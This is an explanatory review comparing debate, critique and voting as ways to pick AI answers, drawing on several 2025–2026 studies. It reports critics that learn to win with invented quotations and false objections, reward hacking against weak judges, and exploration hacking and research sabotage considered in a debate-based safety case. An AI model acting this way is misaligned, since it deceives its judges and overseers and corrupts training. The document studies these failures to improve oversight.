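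Training did overcome an instruction to give a wrong final answer. The generator obeyed at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." By the end, its accuracy had climbed to about the same peak as without the instruction. The model seems to have learned that a correct solution was the easier way to win. The generator also recovered without a critic, so most of the recovery came from the judge's rewards. A prompt is also a much milder test than an interest acquired in training, which a generator with a stake in 48 might have.

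When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. A rebuttal from the generator offset much of this, bringing accuracy close to that of the stronger judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals had made no measurable difference with the stronger judge or in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied.

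One side experiment came closer to a contest between two named answers. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, without arguments, and rewarded the one it judged better. Kenton and colleagues hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one, but the model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. The test was preliminary and had no debaters, who might have exposed the tricks that worked on the judge. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that competition between two answers is enough.

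The study also measured only how often one attempt was right, which is the figure that matters for a system that returns the generator's first answer. It didn't report whether debate training made a set of ten or a hundred attempts more likely to include a right answer. Training on true labels can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering that likelihood.

### A less favourable result

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a similar design, including a weaker judge, a version without a critic and a comparison with true labels. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse.

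Solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training the generator only requires that right answers earn a higher reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's false objections reduce these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, yet a right answer is still 30 percentage points more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one. Training stops improving the answers only when that difference disappears, for example because the critic wins every time.

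A model trained by debate might therefore give users good answers even if its debates are poor. But users couldn't use the same debates to check those answers, since a judge that rejects 60% of right answers is of little use.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of their problems and judge most solutions. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it has more to gain from inventing some. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because DeepMind's critics also took over on harder problems until the researchers limited how much they could write. The studies also differ in their models, data and training methods, so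 comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

They also leave open how much the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, which selected the best of many sampled speeches instead of training the debaters, found that a critique raised accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. Selection can only pick among speeches the model already produces, so it may understate what training would do, including how well a critic can learn to fool the judge.

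### Answers the model never tries

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for a developer to rely on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

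Their argument requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, at which neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Ordinary training shows only that the rewards have stopped rising. In the clock example, two debaters that never name 44 will both settle on 48. Their training looks finished because no other answer they try does better, even though 44 would win 70% of the time.

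Buhl and colleagues are most concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. They worry less about a model that fails to try an answer because it can't think of one. A model that knew the answer was 44 but preferred to keep saying 48 could hack exploration by never saying 44 during training. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards.

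They suggest several ways to look for such evidence. A developer could draw many answers from a trusted model and check whether the best of them would have earned more reward than the debaters' answers. It could also hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't missing a much better strategy. In the clock example, an opponent that discovered 44 would cut the win rate of a debater stuck on 48 from 50% to 30%. But an opponent with the same blind spot wouldn't discover 44, and the test would wrongly suggest that nothing was missing.

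Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, which they call a major gap in their argument. They add that exploration is much more useful if the reward is trustworthy. If the judge prefers 48, a model that explores more widely will only become more confident in 48 or find an even more persuasive mistake.

A developer could also show the debaters answers from people or other models and let them adopt any that win. A model that never samples 44 could then still reach it. This would bring back an outside generator, but a less powerful one, because its answers would have to compete with any the debaters could find themselves.

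### Checking an answer that already exists

Some recent theory leaves the choice of answer out of the debate. In the October 2026 protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the output exists before the debate starts. In the paper's running example, an AI agent called Alice has written a social science paper, and the debate is about whether a claim in it is true. Alice first answers yes or no. One of those two answers must be right, so coverage is not a problem for that question.

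Alice then breaks the claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Suppose the claim holds if most published papers in the field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the claim, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so her opponent, Bob, has at least a 25% chance of finding one of them by picking at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

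Bob's choice becomes the next claim to break down, and after a fixed number of rounds a person judges the claim that remains. If Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false claim in each of two rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a wrong answer, and running 47 independent debates raises that chance to at least 95%.

Bob only has to see how much Alice's conclusion depends on each of her smaller claims, then pick one at random, weighted by that dependence. He doesn't need to know which claims are false, so the protocol is less vulnerable to shared blind spots than a debate in which he has to find the mistake himself, as long as whoever checks the last claim can judge it correctly.

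Alice, on the other hand, needs to know a lot. The proof that she can always win with an honest answer assumes that she can solve every smaller problem and find a breakdown that isn't too sensitive. If her paper is wrong, the protocol can expose the error, but no step requires either debater to write a better one. For the clock question, the protocol could establish that 48 is wrong, but it could confirm 44 only if somebody proposed it.

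## Does debating the candidates beat simpler ways of choosing among them?

Once 44 is on the list, the system still has to choose it, and a debate takes a lot of computation. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the samples, even if that answer doesn't make up more than half of them. A judge can also score the answers without hearing any arguments. A fair comparison gives all of these methods the same candidates, because otherwise one may look better only because it had better answers to choose from.

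### When a vote fails

In the clock example, a vote returns 48, which has five of the ten samples, and more samples won't help because they make the model's most common answer more likely to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over 11 samples is right 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right 98% of the time. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is right 25% of the time with 11 samples and 2% with 101.

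A right answer can win a vote with far fewer than half the samples if the errors are scattered. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 7%, and a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter like this, which makes a vote hard to improve on. But a shared misconception such as "twice an hour" puts most of the errors on one answer.

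Weighting the votes by confidence is a common refinement. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which this did slightly better than a plain vote, provided the researchers first corrected the models' stated confidence. Weighting would favor 44 only if the model were much more confident in it than in 48.

Debate beats a vote if it gains more on questions where the most frequent candidate is wrong than it loses on questions where that candidate is right. Suppose the right answer is the most frequent candidate on 70% of questions, a less frequent candidate on 15%, and missing on the other 15%. A vote gets 70% right. If debate picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is the most frequent candidate, it loses 7 percentage points. To match the vote, debate then has to pick the right answer on about 47% of the questions where that answer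 is a less frequent candidate. On a harder test, the right answer might be the most frequent candidate on 30% of questions and a less frequent one on another 30%. At the same 90% rate, debate loses only 3 points and has to pick the right answer on 10% of the questions where it is less frequent. Debate therefore has more to gain on hard questions, as long as the right answer is among the candidates.

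A judge who only reads the answers can also choose one that few candidates gave, but has to find the mistakes without the debaters' help. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, such a judge did about as well as one who also read the speeches. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compared this kind of judge with a vote, using the same four candidates per question. On one set of 30 questions, the judge chose correctly on 10% and the vote on 20%, a difference of three questions. The judge was ahead by 1.0 percentage point on 500 school-level mathematics problems and by 0.3 on 300 questions about documents. The larger samples suggest that the two methods were about equally good.

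### Fifty solutions and their critics

Arcadia Alignment's experiment tests most directly whether arguments improve a judge's choices, because each method chose from the same pool of 50 solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, with its reasoning mode off to save money. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was right, and its probability of "yes" was the solution's score.

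The group varied how hard the system selected for high scores. In the mildest version it took a solution at random. In stronger versions it drew *n* solutions from the pool, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the highest score. If *r* is a solution's rank in a pool of *N*, with the best solution ranked *N*, its chance of being chosen is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 therefore has an 18% chance of being chosen when *n* is 10 and a 33% chance when *n* is 20. The group treated this as a low-compute substitute for training, which also shifts a model towards high-scoring outputs.

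The experiment covered 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. In a preliminary test of eight attempts, the model had solved each question more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, so selection can make a large difference on these questions.

When the judge saw only the solutions, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy even though the judge's scores kept rising. The judge gave its highest scores to incorrect programs that looked right, and a wider search found more of them. A system that selects by judge alone can therefore become less accurate as it samples more.

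Adding one critique of each solution generally gave higher accuracy than using the judge alone, and on the programming problems it removed the decline. A rebuttal by the solution's author raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the proofs. Lean can check proofs without a debate, but the result shows that the last speaker can persuade a judge to dismiss a sound objection.

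A critique and a rebuttal also take extra computation, which the system could have used to write better solutions. As a control, the group had Sonnet 4.6 write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programs and puzzles, but it did worse on the Lean proofs. Even with the extra thinking, stronger selection by the judge alone still lowered accuracy on two of the three sets of tasks. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped somewhat when it worked alone on the programming problems, but otherwise made little difference.

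### Does a stronger critic help?

The group also selected among critiques, favouring those that most lowered the judge's score, but this made almost no difference to accuracy. With rebuttals included, stronger critics seemed to help slightly on the programming problems, but the effect was within the margin of error. Arcadia calls the result inconclusive, which seems right, because selecting harder among both solutions and critiques leaves fewer distinct ones and makes the estimates noisier.

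On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics did help, apparently because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. One of the examples is less reassuring than it looks. The task was to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with several arms, starting from the centre. The program used a formula guessed from a single example. For a centre with two endpoints, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5 (one step to reach an end and, on average, four more to reach the other).

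The weak critique incorrectly gave the number as 6 and concluded that the formula matched. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strong critique gave 4, which was also wrong, and concluded that the formula didn't match, which brought the judge's estimate to zero. Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail on that input, but a similar error could lead the judge to reject a correct program, so selecting the most damaging critique partly selects for errors that the judge can't catch.

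A follow-up analysis posted under the research note compared two ways to use additional critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved selection a lot. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several imperfect opinions about whether an answer is right, which is similar to taking a vote.

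These results rest on few questions. The group repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions that the model solved sometimes but not always, and found similar trends. The study is good evidence that a weak judge can choose better with a critique than without one. It leaves open whether debate beats voting, because the group didn't compare the two. Voting would be awkward for programs and proofs, since two correct ones rarely share the same text.

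### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Most comparisons between debate and voting concern the other family of methods called debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain from these methods to the vote. Its main theorem is that, under the paper's assumptions, each model's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that a round of discussion can raise or lower the belief but doesn't change it on average.

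For example, suppose a model has counted three opinions for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then receives an answer from a peer that is also right 60% of the time. If the peer gives the right answer, the count becomes four to two and the belief rises to 67%. If the peer gives the wrong answer, the count becomes three to three and the belief falls to 50%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60%.

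The calculation treats each message as one more vote, regardless of the reasons it contains. The result changes if sound arguments are more convincing than unsound ones. Suppose the model counts a right message as two opinions because it can follow the argument, and a wrong message as one. Its expected belief then rises from 60% to about 63%, and further rounds can raise it more. If the wrong argument is more convincing, expected belief falls. Whether debate helps therefore depends on whether true answers are easier to argue for convincingly, which is the assumption behind debate. *Debate or Vote* reports that experiments support the martingale behaviour, but it also covers a more general setting in which the theorem's condition may not hold.

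In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the results of debate depend a lot on what the debaters are trying to do. In their main test, models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error. They compared a competitive debate before a judge, a discussion aimed at consensus, and a collaborative format in which the models are told to add missing evidence and concede correct points. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with each in turn as first debater and judge.

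| Method | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Llama 3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| That model alone | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Vote | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 80.2 |
| Consensus discussion | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 86.2 |

The score, called F2, penalizes missed errors more than false alarms, so a checker can score well by flagging many responses. If 60% of the responses had errors, a checker that flagged every response would score 88. Competitive debate did badly mainly because the debaters persuaded the judge to dismiss real errors. How much the score fell depended heavily on the judge, and it fell little when Llama judged. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own debate with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the score fell to 24.9.

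Over ten runs with the two similar models, collaborative debate beat the better single model by 2.1 to 2.6 points. It also beat self-consistency when both used about 14,700 tokens per response, and it beat a vote that pooled up to 28 samples from the two models. The advantage depended on having a useful partner, since GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone but 79.4 when debating with a much weaker Mistral model.

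The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that competition alone can't guarantee an improvement, because if debaters care only about winning, there is an equilibrium in which their speeches give the judge no information. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case and is consistent with experiments in which competitive debate helps. Their argument for collaboration assumes that debaters are rewarded for the information they give the judge. In the experiments, the models were only instructed to act as if they were, so the results don't show what would happen after training with real rewards.

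### Letting the models change their minds

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison on 620 multiple-choice questions at graduate level or beyond. Two models had given different answers to each question, one of them correct, so a plain vote would always tie. In standard debate, each model spent five rounds defending its first answer to a much weaker judge. In their alternative, Disagreement Resolution, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on (the crux), and after each exchange, each model either kept its answer or adopted the other's.

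Judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution, 57.0% after reading two separate cases that didn't respond to each other, and 49.2% after debate. The debate result is about what they would have achieved by picking one of the two models' answers at random. On their own, judges got only 19.6% of the questions right.

The judge hardly took part in Disagreement Resolution. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and in the cases examined, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The method gives the user a correct answer more often, but it is a weak check on the models, because if debate leads them to agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it.

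Always taking the more accurate model's answer would also have given 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution, but a developer would need test questions with known answers to find out which model that is. To remove the more accurate model's advantage, Jiang and colleagues reran the comparison on questions where each model had been right about half the time. Averaged over their 12 conditions, Disagreement Resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%, while always trusting the same model would get about 50%. In Disagreement Resolution, the models therefore moved each other towards the truth on balance.

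The researchers also tried stronger judges with one pair of models. Disagreement Resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed debate by about 3 points with the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a capable judge can learn from watching two sides argue, while a weak judge gets confused. They tested only honest models that followed instructions, but the case for adversarial debate is strongest when one model might be trying to deceive.

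### Human judges and model judges

If the outcome depends heavily on the judge, results with model judges may not carry over to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and model judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The first choice shows what the judge decided from the statements alone.

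Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is encouraging, but the debate group started unusually low, given that the study deliberately balanced judges with true and false beliefs about each topic and guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages are consistent with about 90 judges, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points either way on the final figure.

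Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models were already right on most questions, so debate could change more correct judgments than incorrect ones. People knew less at the start, which may explain part of the difference between their results and the models'.

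The study also shows that debate and voting can work together. When small groups of people read a debate and then voted, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting the group members talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Voting brought no significant gain for model judges, even with seven of them, because copies of one model share their mistakes and so can't cancel out each other's errors as people can.

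### What each method costs

Suppose a system draws ten samples, as in the clock example, a debate takes four speeches and one verdict, and a critique takes one speech and one verdict. The table gives the total model calls when the samples contain four distinct answers and when all ten differ.

| Method | Four distinct answers | Ten distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 10 | 10 |
| Judge scores each answer | 14 | 20 |
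| One debate between two answers | 15 | 15 |
| Critique and verdict on each answer | 18 | 30 |
| Debate between every pair | 40 | 235 |

Later calls in a debate process more tokens, because a model must read everything said so far before each new speech. In tests by Fan and colleagues, debate used about four to six times as many tokens as a single reasoned answer and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

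Arcadia used 52,500 calls per question because it measured many levels of selection, and a working system would need far fewer. About 95% of the calls were rebuttals. Without them, Arcadia would have used about 2,550 calls per question, which would have cost roughly 25 dollars if every call cost the same.

### Debating only when the samples disagree

A system can save calls by holding a debate only when the sampled answers differ. If all ten samples give 48, it returns 48 without a debate. If 30% of questions produce disagreement and each of those has four distinct answers, debating every pair of answers on only those questions takes an average of 19 calls per question instead of 40.

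Skipping debates can also protect right answers. Across six datasets, Fan and colleagues found that debate corrected the single model's answer on 4.9% to 19.1% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 3.4% to 14.0%. Most of the other questions had a right answer both before and after debate, so debating them was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debate improved when they skipped questions on which both models agreed, although it still did worse than the collaborative format.

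A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for disagreement between samples, because Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with confidence as high as right ones. Comparing several samples is more informative but requires several calls, so their classifier uses a single response.

The weakness of this approach is that samples can agree on a wrong answer. If a model answers 48 nine times out of ten, five samples will all say 48 in 59% of cases, and the system will return it without a debate. These are the questions on which a vote is also certain to fail, so selective debate leaves out some of the cases where debate could have helped most. (A debate limited to the sampled answers couldn't help either, because 44 isn't among them, but a critic could still object to 48.)

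The results from Zhang and colleagues show how often candidates can agree on a wrong answer. All four candidates agreed on 352 of the 500 mathematics problems, but the most frequent answer was right on only 279, so at least 73 of the unanimous answers, or about one in five, were wrong. On the questions about documents, the candidates agreed on 172 of 300 and the vote was right on only 46, so at least 126 unanimous answers counted as wrong. These rates are probably higher than for a good current model, because the candidates came from four closely related versions of a small model and the scoring required an exact match with the official answer. They still show that agreement among similar models can be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

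Agreement is more informative when the samples come from different models. In the pairs that Chen and colleagues tested, the other model gave the right verdict on 18% to 77% of the questions that the better model got wrong. The models disagreed on those questions, so the system would have held a debate. To look for mistakes that all the models share, the system could send even unanimous answers to a critic. That adds two calls to the ten already used for sampling, but unlike a vote, it has the critic look for what is wrong with the answer 48.
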